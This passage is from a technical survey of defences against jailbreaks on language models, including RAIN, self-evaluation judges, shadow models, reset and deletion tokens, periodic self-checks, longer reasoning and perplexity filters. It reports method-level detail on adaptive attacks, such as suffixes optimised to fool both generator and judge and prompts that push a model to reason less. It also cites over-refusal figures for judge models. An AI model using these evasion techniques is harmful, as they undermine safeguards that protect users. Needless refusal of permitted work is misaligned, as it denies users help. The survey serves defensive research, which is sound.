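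If a model ordinarily writes 50 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes 8 seconds. The user waits 32 seconds if generation takes four times as long, and 2 minutes and 40 seconds if it takes twenty times as long. Other checks during generation can be far quicker. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that generation with its method takes 1.12 to 1.48 times as long as usual, although on a different model and different prompts.

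RAIN also makes it harder to stream a response, that is, to display it as the model writes it. The product can show each piece only after RAIN has chosen it, because RAIN discards most of the text from its trial searches and the judge may have rejected that text as harmful. The user therefore sees short bursts with pauses between them, and the pauses are longest where the search needs the most attempts. Longer pieces would give the judge more text to evaluate, but each would take longer to appear. If the developer also wants to check the finished response, the product has to withhold all of it until the check is done.

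Li and colleagues call the delay acceptable. They suggest, as future work, that a developer could avoid it by using RAIN to write a set of good responses and then training the model on them. That would move the extra computation from use to training, but it would also change the model's weights and leave the model without RAIN's search to protect it at run time.

### What other researchers found

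Ganon and colleagues also tested RAIN against four attacks, using AdvBench requests and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge. GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches, while DeepInception uses a fixed template. The fourth attack is called "Adaptive" because its inventors tailor it to the target model, but they did not design it against RAIN. Each cell gives the attack success rate without and then with RAIN.

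| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | DeepInception | "Adaptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7% → 4% | 61% → 25% | 5% → 3% | 93% → 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% → 44% | 93% → 75% | 44% → 38% | 88% → 78% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% → 76% | 69% → 36% | 54% → 33% | 91% → 88% |

The result for GCG on Vicuna 7B is very close to the original one from Li and colleagues, who also found a 14-point fall, from 86% to 72%. The two teams may have used different tests of harm, so the agreement is some evidence that the small effect on this model is real.

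RAIN lowered the attack success rate in all twelve cases, from an average of 63% to 49%. Ganon and colleagues' competing method lowered the average to 19%. A perplexity filter, which is much simpler than RAIN, stopped every GCG attack but had no effect on the "Adaptive" attack. Because all three models were small, the test gives little evidence of how well RAIN defends the larger models on which it had worked best.

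*When LLM Meets DRL* (2024) tested RAIN on one larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, and on small versions of Vicuna and Llama-2. RAIN again reduced the success of all four automated attacks on all three models, but the strongest attack still obtained answers to between 50% and 86% of the harmful questions.

RAIN was less effective against persuasive prompts in ordinary language. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) reports that RAIN lowered their success rate by 32 percentage points on one model, 24 on another and 4 on a third, leaving rates of 60%, 70% and 88%. In general, the defences in this test helped more advanced models less, whereas Li and colleagues had found that RAIN helped larger models more. The set-up may partly explain the disagreement. The paper classes RAIN as a way of detecting harmful queries, but RAIN searches through possible responses, so the test may have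 covered the model's judgement without the full search.

The newest model in any of these tests is Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and there appear to be no independent results for RAIN on current models. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence against adversarial suffixes with twelve others, but not with RAIN. It followed the selection in an existing benchmark, which consists largely of separate filters, so RAIN's absence is not evidence that it fails. However, the results do not show how RAIN would compare with the defences that researchers now use as baselines.

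### When the attacker knows about the judge

Li and colleagues claim robustness only to static attacks, because an adaptive test would require designing a new attack, which they considered outside the paper's scope. This limit matters because of how a suffix search works.

The search aims for a compliant opening with tokens a₁ to aₙ. Du and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

L = −[log P(a₁ | request, suffix) + … + log P(aₙ | request, suffix, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

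Every term in L concerns the probability of a token in the response. RAIN's judge instead calculates the probability that the model will answer "harmless" or "harmful" after reading an instruction, the conversation and part of a response. L does not reward a suffix for changing that answer, so a suffix may cause a model to write a harmful opening that the same model still labels "harmful" when judging it.

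An attacker who knows about the judge can add its verdict to the quantity that the attack minimises, and with access to the weights can measure a prompt's effect on both. RAIN could make such an attack harder because the model judges many unfinished texts, with the two labels in both orders, and the attacker cannot know in advance which texts RAIN's search will sample. An input that deceives the judge once may fail on the next piece. None of the tests above measures how much harder the attack becomes, because none included an attack designed to deceive RAIN's judge.

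An attacker may not need a suffix to do this. The model may rate a harmful answer as harmless because it looks innocent, such as practical instructions inside a story, even if the attacker does nothing to manipulate its evaluation. The high success rates of persuasive prompts in the 2024 test are consistent with this, though that test does not separate errors of judgement from failures of the search.

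Attackers can also repeat a request. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unaltered harmful request, and the success rate was 50% by the Qwen3 evaluator's scoring. They did not test RAIN, which should make each attempt less likely to succeed. But RAIN samples its candidates at random, so repeating a request can produce a different result, and Li and colleagues do not report how success grows with the number of attempts.

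The same problem affects any defence in which a language model checks the output. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes such checks as "a very strong baseline defense" for rules that a model can easily verify. It also reports the objection that an attacker with enough resources should in principle be able to evade them, and recommends adaptive attacks to test how much protection remains.

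## Asking a model to judge a whole prompt or response

RAIN has a model evaluate unfinished pieces of text many times during a single response. Another form of self-evaluation uses less compute because the model answers only one question about a whole prompt or response. If the model classifies the text as harmful, the software returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise the user gets the response unchanged. This method needs no training or access to the model's weights, so a developer can add it to a model that runs on another company's computers.

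In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) ask a judge model whether a finished response contains harmful content, and tell it to reply "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". The judge can be a second copy of the model that wrote the response. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B both as writers and as judges, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each.

Both judges caught at least 98% of the harmful responses when the question came after the text. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms, but Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own harmless responses and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came before the text, those two figures rose to 42% and 80%, and Llama 2 flagged a response about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think a model becomes too cautious when it is told, before it starts reading, to look for harm.

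They conclude that the check reduces attack success to "virtually 0", but their test can't support so strong a claim. They picked clearly harmful responses by hand, so the judges faced few borderline cases. They also left out adversarial suffixes because their attempt to compute them failed. Llama 2 sometimes ignored the required wording, so they sorted its verdicts by hand. A working filter would need a rule for unclear verdicts, and would either block some harmless text or let some harmful text through.

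### Three places for the judge

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests adversarial suffixes and compares three versions of the check, which differ in what the judge reads.

| The judge reads | Cost | Missing context | How the attacker's words reach the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Lowest, since a blocked prompt needs no response | What the model would answer | Directly |
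| The response | Higher, since the model writes responses that the software then discards | What the user asked | Only if the model repeats them |
| Both | Highest, since the judge also has more to read | Earlier conversations | Directly, and through the response |

With a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 400, the judge reads 100, 400 or 500 tokens, depending on whether it checks the prompt, the response or both. It writes only a word or a short sentence, so each check is fairly quick. Brown and colleagues needed roughly 20 minutes to generate 100 responses and 2 minutes to judge 100, so a check adds about a tenth to the time, far less than RAIN does. But a judge that reads the response delays the first word the user sees.

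A judge most needs to see the question when the response is short or depends on it. For example, a judge can't interpret "Yes, twenty minutes is long enough" without the question. But a judge that reads the question also reads any suffix attached to it, so Brown and colleagues expected a judge that sees only the response to be harder to attack.

### The test with suffixes

They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Li and colleagues had used for RAIN. For the harmless set, they had GPT-4 write more than 200 requests, such as how to change the oil in a car, and chose 100 by hand. Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2 wrote the responses. The judges were Vicuna-7B, Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-4. They instructed the Vicuna judge to act as a "security officer" and answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

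Without a judge, adversarial suffixes succeeded on 95% of the harmful requests to Vicuna, 89% of those to Mistral and 45% of those to Llama-2. With any of the four judges, success fell to nearly zero for every model, whether the judge read the prompt, the response or both. When Vicuna judged its own exchanges, the rate was 0% if it read only the prompt or only the response, and 3% if it read both.

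Three commercial moderation services did much worse. When they checked Vicuna's responses, attacks still succeeded 86% of the time with OpenAI's service, 60% with Perspective and 56% with Azure's.

Brown and colleagues also give F1 scores, which combine detections and errors in one number, for the services' checks on prompts. If a filter detects d of 100 harmful prompts, its score is 2d / (100 + d), so we can work out d from the score. Azure's service detected 72 of the 100 harmful prompts without a suffix and 3 with one. OpenAI's detected 10 without a suffix and 7 with one. The suffix explains Azure's failure on prompts, but OpenAI's service missed nearly all of them even without it. The suffix can't easily explain the failures on responses, because the services did not receive the prompt in that test. They probably did not recognise the instructions in the responses as harmful.

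### Harm or a strange string

A judge might block a suffixed prompt because the request is harmful or because the suffix looks odd. Brown and colleagues also added suffixes to harmless requests, which helps to tell the two reasons apart. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless requests each judge wrongly flagged when it read only the prompt. The placeholder is a meaningless string not optimised to attack a model.

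| Judge | Request alone | With a placeholder | With an attack suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Vicuna | 2 | 91 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 68 |

The three open judges flagged every prompt with an attack suffix, whether the request was harmful or not, so their perfect score on harmful prompts with suffixes is no evidence that they recognised the harm. Vicuna flagged most requests even with the placeholder. GPT-4 flagged 99 of the harmful prompts with suffixes and 68 of the harmless ones, so the request still influenced its verdict, though much less than without a suffix.

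Brown and colleagues are unsure what a model should do with prompts that have adversarial suffixes. Blocking them all may be reasonable, since people hardly ever type such strings by accident. But a perplexity filter can also reject strange strings, with less computation, and success at blocking these prompts does not predict success against a jailbreak in ordinary English.

A defence can detect a suffix without judging harm. *SPIN* (Zhou, Yang and Mao, 2024) asked a model to repeat the user's prompt exactly, or added a question about the capital of France. Models usually managed both tasks with benign prompts, but suffixes interfered because their random-looking tokens are hard to reproduce and disrupt the answer to the added question. The repetition test can also flag harmful requests, since a model may refuse to repeat them. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024)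 likewise proposes repetition as an alternative to asking a model to classify text.

The response-only check gives better evidence that the judges detect harm. The judge's input did not include the suffix, yet attack success against Vicuna fell to 0%, and Vicuna wrongly flagged only about 3 of 100 responses to harmless requests.

The figures for harmless requests with suffixes may also be unreliable. By the same measure, Azure's service flagged all 100 of them and OpenAI's flagged 69. Yet the F1 scores imply that Azure's service flagged only 3 of the harmful prompts with suffixes and OpenAI's only 7. A filter that reacts to a suffix should flag both kinds. Unless the suffixes differed in some important way, one set of figures is probably wrong.

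Another weakness is that Brown and colleagues counted any response without refusal words as harmful. This rule can count nonsense as a successful attack and miss a harmful answer that includes a polite disclaimer. A similar rule agreed poorly with human labels in Chao and colleagues' comparison, so the 95% starting rate may be too high. The 0% rate with Vicuna judging prompts is more reliable, because Vicuna blocked all 100 prompts and left no responses to score.

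### An attack on both models

A judge with the same weights as the generator may share its weaknesses. The suffixes in the main test targeted only the generator, so Brown and colleagues also optimised suffixes against the generator and the judge together. For the response-only check, they tried to make the generator's answer include text aimed at the judge. In the table, "generator complied" is the share of attempts in which the generator did not refuse, and "attack succeeded" is the share that also got past the judge.

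| Judge | Reads | Generator complied | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Prompt | 81% | 57% |
| Llama-2 | Prompt | 27% | 27% |
| Vicuna | Response | 67% | 67% |
| Llama-2 | Response | 23% | 21% |
| Vicuna | Both | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-2 | Both | 28% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | Both | 43% | 10% |

The attacks on Vicuna's prompt check raised the success rate from 0% to 57%, and to 59% in another version of the test. A suffix that has to influence two models is less effective against the generator. Vicuna complied with 81% of these prompts, compared with 95% when the suffix targeted it alone. For every combination, the success rate stayed below that of the same generator with no defence.

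The response-only check, which was meant to keep the attacker's words from the judge, gave the worst result. Vicuna passed every harmful response it had written under this attack. When Brown and colleagues let Vicuna read the prompt as well, the same kind of attack succeeded 21% of the time, even though the generator complied more often. In this test, seeing the harmful request helped the judge more than being shielded from the attacker's words did. One pair of models is too little evidence to choose a placement for every product, but it shows that an attacker can still influence a judge that doesn't see the prompt.

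GPT-4's low figure of 10% seems to come from a weaker test. The generator complied at exactly the same rate as in the test with Vicuna as judge, which suggests that Brown and colleagues reused a suffix optimised against Vicuna. If so, the attack was transferred to GPT-4, and a suffix optimised against GPT-4 itself might do better. Brown and colleagues describe their attacks as baseline demonstrations, not as the strongest possible.

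### A shadow model

A judge can also run alongside the generator. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sends each prompt to two models at once. The target model starts to answer, but the software holds back its text while a "shadow" model checks the prompt for anything harmful. If the shadow model outputs "No", the software releases the response as the target model writes it. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that mentions the harmful part.

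This arrangement adds little delay because "No" is a very short answer, often ready before the target model has written anything. In three of the four configurations tested, over 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay. Attacks took longer to judge. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the delay averaged 0.35 seconds across several attacks. The developer still pays for a second model on every prompt, and for any text that the target model writes before the shadow model blocks it.

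Wang and colleagues wrote two instructions for the shadow model. Under the first, it quotes the part of the prompt that might break its safety rules. Under the second, it summarises the user's true intent in a sentence, then judges that summary. The intent instruction cut the average success rate of ten kinds of attack against GPT-3.5 from 65.5% to 23.6%, and the quoting instruction cut the average against GPT-4 from 31.5% to 5.0%. On 805 ordinary prompts, the share that received an answer fell by half a percentage point for GPT-3.5 and 2.7 points for GPT-4. These prompts did not resemble harmful ones, so the test would miss much over-refusal. For nine of the ten attacks, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal words.

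The wording of the instruction mattered a lot for GPT-3.5, the weaker model. It answered 25.6% of a set of hand-written jailbreaks, but failed to flag 98.2% of them when asked to quote the harmful part. With the intent instruction, it missed only 1.5%. A model can therefore be much worse at flagging jailbreaks than at refusing them if the instruction does not suit it. For GPT-4, the simpler quoting instruction worked better on average.

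The results also show how much the target model's failures overlap with the judge's. If the target model answers a share *a* of the attacks and the judge independently misses a share *m*, then *a* × *m* of the attacks should get past both. The table compares this expected share with the observed share for GPT-4 in both roles, with the quoting instruction.

| Attack | Target model answered | Judge missed | Expected if independent | Got past both |
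|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the request in readable language | 33% | 11% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Indirect clues replace the open request | 90% | 27% | 24.3% | 26% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 7.6% | 14.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

For the Bengali requests, the two roles failed almost independently, and the combination was far safer than either alone. For the rewritten requests, the target model answered nearly every prompt that the judge missed, so multiplying the two failure rates would have understated the risk almost threefold. This makes sense because the rewriting attack keeps revising a request until it seems acceptable, and a request that the model accepts as an assistant may also be one it accepts as a judge. Using a different model as the judge might make shared failures less common, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

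### Newer models as judges

Asking a newer general model a plain question can work better than buying a specialised product. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, told six general models to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. In tests run in January and February 2025, GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful prompts, both in plain form and as jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the benign ones. All six models scored better overall than five supervision products on the market. The best of those products was a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt, and it wrongly flagged 18.9% of benign prompts.

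Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more than specialised rules. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, since it supplied the first labels for the test set, but the other five general models beat the products without that help. The result applies only to single prompts, because the judges saw no responses.

Performance also depended on the type of harm. GPT-4 caught every plainly worded request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm but only 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice. DeepSeek V3 caught 3.3% of the expert-advice requests. The instruction did not define "harmful", so a model could easily disagree with the benchmark about less obvious cases. Mariaccia and colleagues left out the Llama models, which failed to answer the yes-or-no question more than half the time.

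The same study found that models often answer prompts that they label harmful when asked separately, with reported rates of up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. These rates are hard to interpret exactly because the accompanying chart also counts prompts that a model labelled benign but refused. Still, they suggest why a second question can help a model with safety training, since the model may answer a request even when it can identify it as harmful.

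Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, are a harder case. Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026), in *Capability-Routed Guard*, tested attacks that exploit those steps against two such models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One existing defence has the model draft an answer and then check it before release. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, this check cut the success rate of an attack based on fictional detail from 97% to 9%, but it reduced the success rate of an attack that hides the harmful goal among harmless-looking reasoning only from 100% to 95%.

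Liu and colleagues argue that such checks are fragile because the model reads the same misleading material when it judges. In their method, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, works out what the user is really asking for and rates the risk. The software blocks high-risk requests. Where possible, it removes the surrounding material from the others before passing them on, and it limits how much the target model may reason about doubtful ones. Gemini then checks the response against the original task. The success rate fell to 0% for the fictional attack and 12% for the hidden-goal attack.

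Besides using a separate judge, this method changes the prompt and restricts reasoning, so the improvement does not come from the judge alone. Liu and colleagues also found that it raised o4-mini's false-positive rate on XSTest's safe but harmful-looking prompts from 4.8% without a defence to 8.8%, compared with 14.4% when the model checked its own draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 11.4% to 12.0% with their method and to 14.4% with the self-check.

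## Later methods that reflect or rewind during generation

RAIN is slow, but it can lead the model to a different response, while a judge that checks finished responses can only release or block them. Later researchers looked for ways to make a model reconsider its response with less computation. Some trained the model to signal problems in its own text. Others inserted a question at fixed intervals during generation, or had the model reason longer before answering.

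### A token that discards the opening

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to produce a special reset token. When it appears, the software gives the user only the text that follows. Asked for a manifesto urging violent protest, one trained model wrote "Sure", produced the reset token, and then asked the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. The text before the token stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer second attempt. RAIN instead removes rejected text before the model continues.

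The training has two stages and needs a safe and an unsafe response to each harmful prompt. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 tests random prefixes of the unsafe response until it finds one that is already unsafe. The first stage then minimises

L = −log P(reset, safe response | prompt, unsafe prefix) − log P(safe response | prompt)

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe prefix appears only to the right of the bar, as a condition, so training does not make the model more likely to write it.

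In the second stage, the model trains on pairs of responses and learns to prefer one response in each pair. In some pairs, the preferred response starts unsafely, resets and then answers safely, while the other stays unsafe to the end. Other pairs discourage needless resets by favouring a safe response over one that starts safely, resets and becomes unsafe. Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the harmful test prompts after the first stage, compared with 49.9% after the second.

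Llama with the reset token gave unsafe responses to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without the token. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned its standard of harm. The advantage was larger when a user could try repeatedly. With ten random samples per prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe response to 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the resetting model.

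Llama reset on half of the harmful prompts, although the comparison model answered only about one in twenty unsafely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets discarded safe text. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system delivered 12% fewer useful tokens per second. An operator can reduce the delay by lowering the reset token's probability, and a small reduction recovered most of the speed with similar safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

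The table shows attack success rates without and then with the reset token. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, which some products allow.

| Attack | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 50.4% → 11.6% | 85.0% → 2.6% |
| AutoDAN (readable prompts) | 82.0% → 60.0% | 84.0% → 37.0% |
| GCG (computed suffixes) | 77.0% → 32.0% | 62.5% → 16.5% |
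| Adaptive suffixes | 82.0% → 27.5% | 73.0% → 21.0% |

The adaptive attacker knew the weights and searched for a suffix that would both produce a harmful response and keep the reset token unlikely at every position. The attack was at most slightly better than ordinary GCG on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma, although it used about four times the computation of GCG's default setting. Llama reset in only 36.5% of these attempts, and in at least 42% it neither reset nor gave a harmful response. Suppressing the reset token probably made the suffix less effective at producing harmful text, much as Brown and colleagues found when a suffix had to influence both a generator and a judge.

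AutoDAN did better than the adaptive attack, even though it didn't target the reset token. Zhang and colleagues say this may be because AutoDAN's long, readable prompts differ greatly from the training examples. They conclude that none of their models is adequately protected against jailbreaks.

### Deleting only the harmful passage

Resetting the whole response is wasteful when a model has written several pages of good code and then one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to return to any earlier point in a response. The model marks the problem with a special token, repeats the harmful passage so that the software can locate it, and writes a replacement. On 300 harmful requests with prefilled openings, this training reduced Gemma 2 2B's attack success rate from 63.7% to 5.0%.

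Repeating the passage takes time. In a later method, which Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, developed, the model names the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. For the training data, they inserted harmful passages into safe answers, so they knew exactly where each deletion should begin and how the answer should continue. The model then practised on its own responses while another language model, the critic, scored them:

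- +1 for a safe response without a deletion, or for deleting a harmful passage and continuing safely and usefully
- −0.2 for deleting a harmful passage but continuing badly
- −0.5 for deleting a harmless passage
- −1 for a harmful response without a deletion

These scores determine how cautious the model should become. Suppose the model estimates that a passage is harmful with probability q, and that it can continue well after deleting it. Deleting the passage has an expected score of q − 0.5(1 − q), and leaving it has an expected score of (1 − q) − q. Deletion scores better when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, so a model maximising its expected score would delete a passage even if it were slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

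On harmful queries, the attack success rate fell from 24–28% to 1–2% across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. When attacks introduced harmful material after a harmless beginning, it fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Sel and colleagues then blocked the deletion tokens on one model, and the success rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model, so deletion at run time accounts for most of the improvement. With a weaker critic, which judged 82% of validation examples correctly, the success rate on harmful queries was still only 2–4%.

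GCG suffixes succeeded 4.7% of the time on AdvBench, and the rate did not change when the attacker also tried to suppress the deletion tokens. This is encouraging, but it does not show how well the defence would hold against a stronger adaptive attack. The defence left scores on knowledge and mathematics tests almost unchanged. However, those tests contain few passages that a model might mistake for harm, so they are a poor measure of how often it would needlessly delete text in, for example, crime fiction.

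### Checks at fixed intervals

Progressive Self-Reflection, the method of Phan and colleagues, does not change the model's weights. Every 32 tokens, the software pauses generation and inserts a check made up of "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful", the text so far and the word "is". It then compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmful" is more likely, the software returns to the last prefix that passed and the model tries again, or the user receives a safe fallback. Otherwise, the software removes this check and generation continues.

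The method works on one response at a time instead of searching a tree as RAIN does. A 400-token answer needs about twelve checks if none fails, and each check only compares two probabilities.

The developer chooses how many checks to make. Four checks cover 128 tokens, and eight cover 256. In the burglar scene, the old man begins to list his tools after about 230 tokens, so four checks would end before he starts. The table shows attack success rates with no checks, one check, and checks until the end of the response. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful instructions, CodeChameleon disguises requests as code, and the language-game prompts hide requests in the rules of a game.

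| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 77.5% → 11.1% → 5.9% | 44.4% → 6.8% → 3.2% |
| GCG | 73.9% → 33.8% → 15.8% | 43.5% → 5.5% → 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% → 4.0% → 0% | 27.0% → 1.0% → 1.0% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% → 92.3% → 60.5% | 93.3% → 67.6% → 30.2% |
| Language games | 88.6% → 85.2% → 46.2% | 95.8% → 93.2% → 84.8% |

On HEx-PHI, a single check after 32 tokens provided most of the benefit, which suggests that harmful answers to these prompts are usually recognisable early. The disguised requests were much harder to catch. Phan and colleagues note that the method can catch only what the underlying model recognises as harmful. They tested existing attacks, none of which was designed to influence the self-check.

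To save time, they also trained a small neural network to predict how many checks a prompt needs. It takes as input the main model's internal representation of the prompt and the first few generated tokens. Its training examples are labelled with the number of checks needed to find harm in a response, or zero for benign prompts. On harmless summarisation tasks, Llama took about 4,000 seconds with the predictor and 4,822 seconds with one check on every response. Prefilling attacks succeeded 8% of the time with the predictor, compared with 10% with the single check. Qwen took 2,752 seconds with the predictor and nearly 4,220 seconds with two fixed checks, at a similar level of safety. However, a disguised request that the predictor misclassifies as benign may receive no checks at all, so attackers can target the predictor as well as the main model.

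### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model can reconsider during its intermediate steps, which are often hidden, before it begins its answer. It needs no particular trigger to do so, and the software discards no part of the answer. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which tested whether more of this reasoning protects a model. They varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models against the attacks.

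The clearest gains came on tasks with an unambiguous rule. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker could write almost anything, such as many examples with the answer 42. For an attack of a given length, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also failed almost completely in most settings when the model used high reasoning effort. In some arithmetic tests, the first small increases in reasoning helped the attacker, apparently because the model needed them to follow the attacker's pattern.

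More reasoning helped much less when the rule was ambiguous. A second language model rewrote harmful requests, learning from each failure, and usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. It often removed the sign of bad intent and asked for general information with both good and bad uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to a mismatch between the evaluator's standard of harm and the model's policy. That explanation is plausible, but useful information still helps an attacker even if the policy allows it.

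Human attackers also found the models harder to defeat at high reasoning effort. Forty red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful prompt against o1-preview at the lowest of five effort levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the benefit did not increase steadily. The study also identified an attack that persuades a model to think less. Except at the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, so unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign.

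Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in open models. They cut off the reasoning at a set limit or inserted the word "Wait" to prolong it. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

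They also considered products that show users the reasoning, where a safe final answer gives little protection if the reasoning is unsafe. If each token has a probability of at least p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens reveal something harmful is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In their tests on harmful requests, the share of reasoning texts free of unsafe content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the limit rose.

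### Newer reasoning models

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), a study of four open models with 7 to 20 billion weights, casts doubt on whether models use this reasoning to decide about safety. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would refuse. When the researchers cut off each reasoning text after a fifth of its length and sampled eight answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed.

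Many requests are plainly harmful or harmless, so a model can decide early and still be right. Ri and colleagues therefore also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. The majority verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds when reasoning was on, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. They also found that existing defences for reasoning models, including several that act at run time, mostly had little effect or increased refusals of harmless prompts.

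These models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that high reasoning effort completely stopped one attack on GPT-OSS-120B, but only reduced its success on Gemma 4 26B from 98.8% to 76.3%. A developer can also tell the model what to reason about. In *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) have the model imagine how a query could lead to a bad response and plan a defence before it answers. They report almost no successful jailbreaks on four models, with outright refusals below 4%.

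### Delay, streaming and the source of the judgement

| Method | What triggers reconsideration | What the software discards | Training of the main model | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | A low self-evaluation score | Trial continuations | None | In bursts |
| Reset token | The model produces the token | The whole response so far | Two stages | Must withhold or withdraw text |
| Deletion by length | The model produces a deletion command | The stated number of tokens | Two stages | With a short delay |
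| Progressive Self-Reflection | "Harmful" is the likelier word | Text since the last passed check | None | In batches of 32 tokens |
| Longer reasoning | Nothing specific | No part of the answer | None beyond reasoning training | Normal once the answer begins |

A reset can come at any point, so a product must withhold the entire response to guarantee that the user never reads a discarded opening. Deletion by length needs a buffer at least as long as the longest deletion. Progressive Self-Reflection suits streaming better because it never rewinds into a prefix that has passed a check, provided the checks continue to the end.

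The reset and deletion methods move most of the computation from use to training. Sel and colleagues spent about 800 GPU hours on each model in 2026, and a developer who uses another company's model usually cannot train it this way. Progressive Self-Reflection avoids that training but slows harmless responses as well. Reasoning can cause the longest wait, since 16,000 reasoning tokens take more than five minutes at 50 tokens per second. However, if a user already wants the reasoning for a difficult task, whatever safety it brings adds no further delay.

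In all these methods, as in RAIN, the model under attack makes the deciding judgement at run time. Sel and colleagues use their critic only in training. In Phan and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-14B, separate detectors stopped some attacks that self-checks missed. CodeChameleon succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model checked itself until the end of the response, but never when either of two small detectors screened the prompts. On the HEx-PHI instructions, however, self-checks cut success from 34.9% to 7.9%, while the detectors made almost no difference.

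## Separate classifiers for prompts and responses

A separate filter classifies text without using the protected model, so it may still block a prompt that misleads the model. Some filters only measure how unusual a text is or search it for fixed strings. Others are language models trained to recognise particular kinds of harm.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks any text that scores above a set threshold. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define perplexity as

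PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · (log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)) ]

A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 100. The model that calculates perplexity can be much smaller than the protected one. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typing error raises the score far more than reversing the meaning, because perplexity depends on how unusual the wording is.

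Computed suffixes have high perplexity because the search chooses tokens for their effect on the model's response, not for readability. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those with a real attack suffix scored above 200. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words in other languages.

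Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on a prompt's perplexity and length, since a suffix makes a prompt longer. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in their test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

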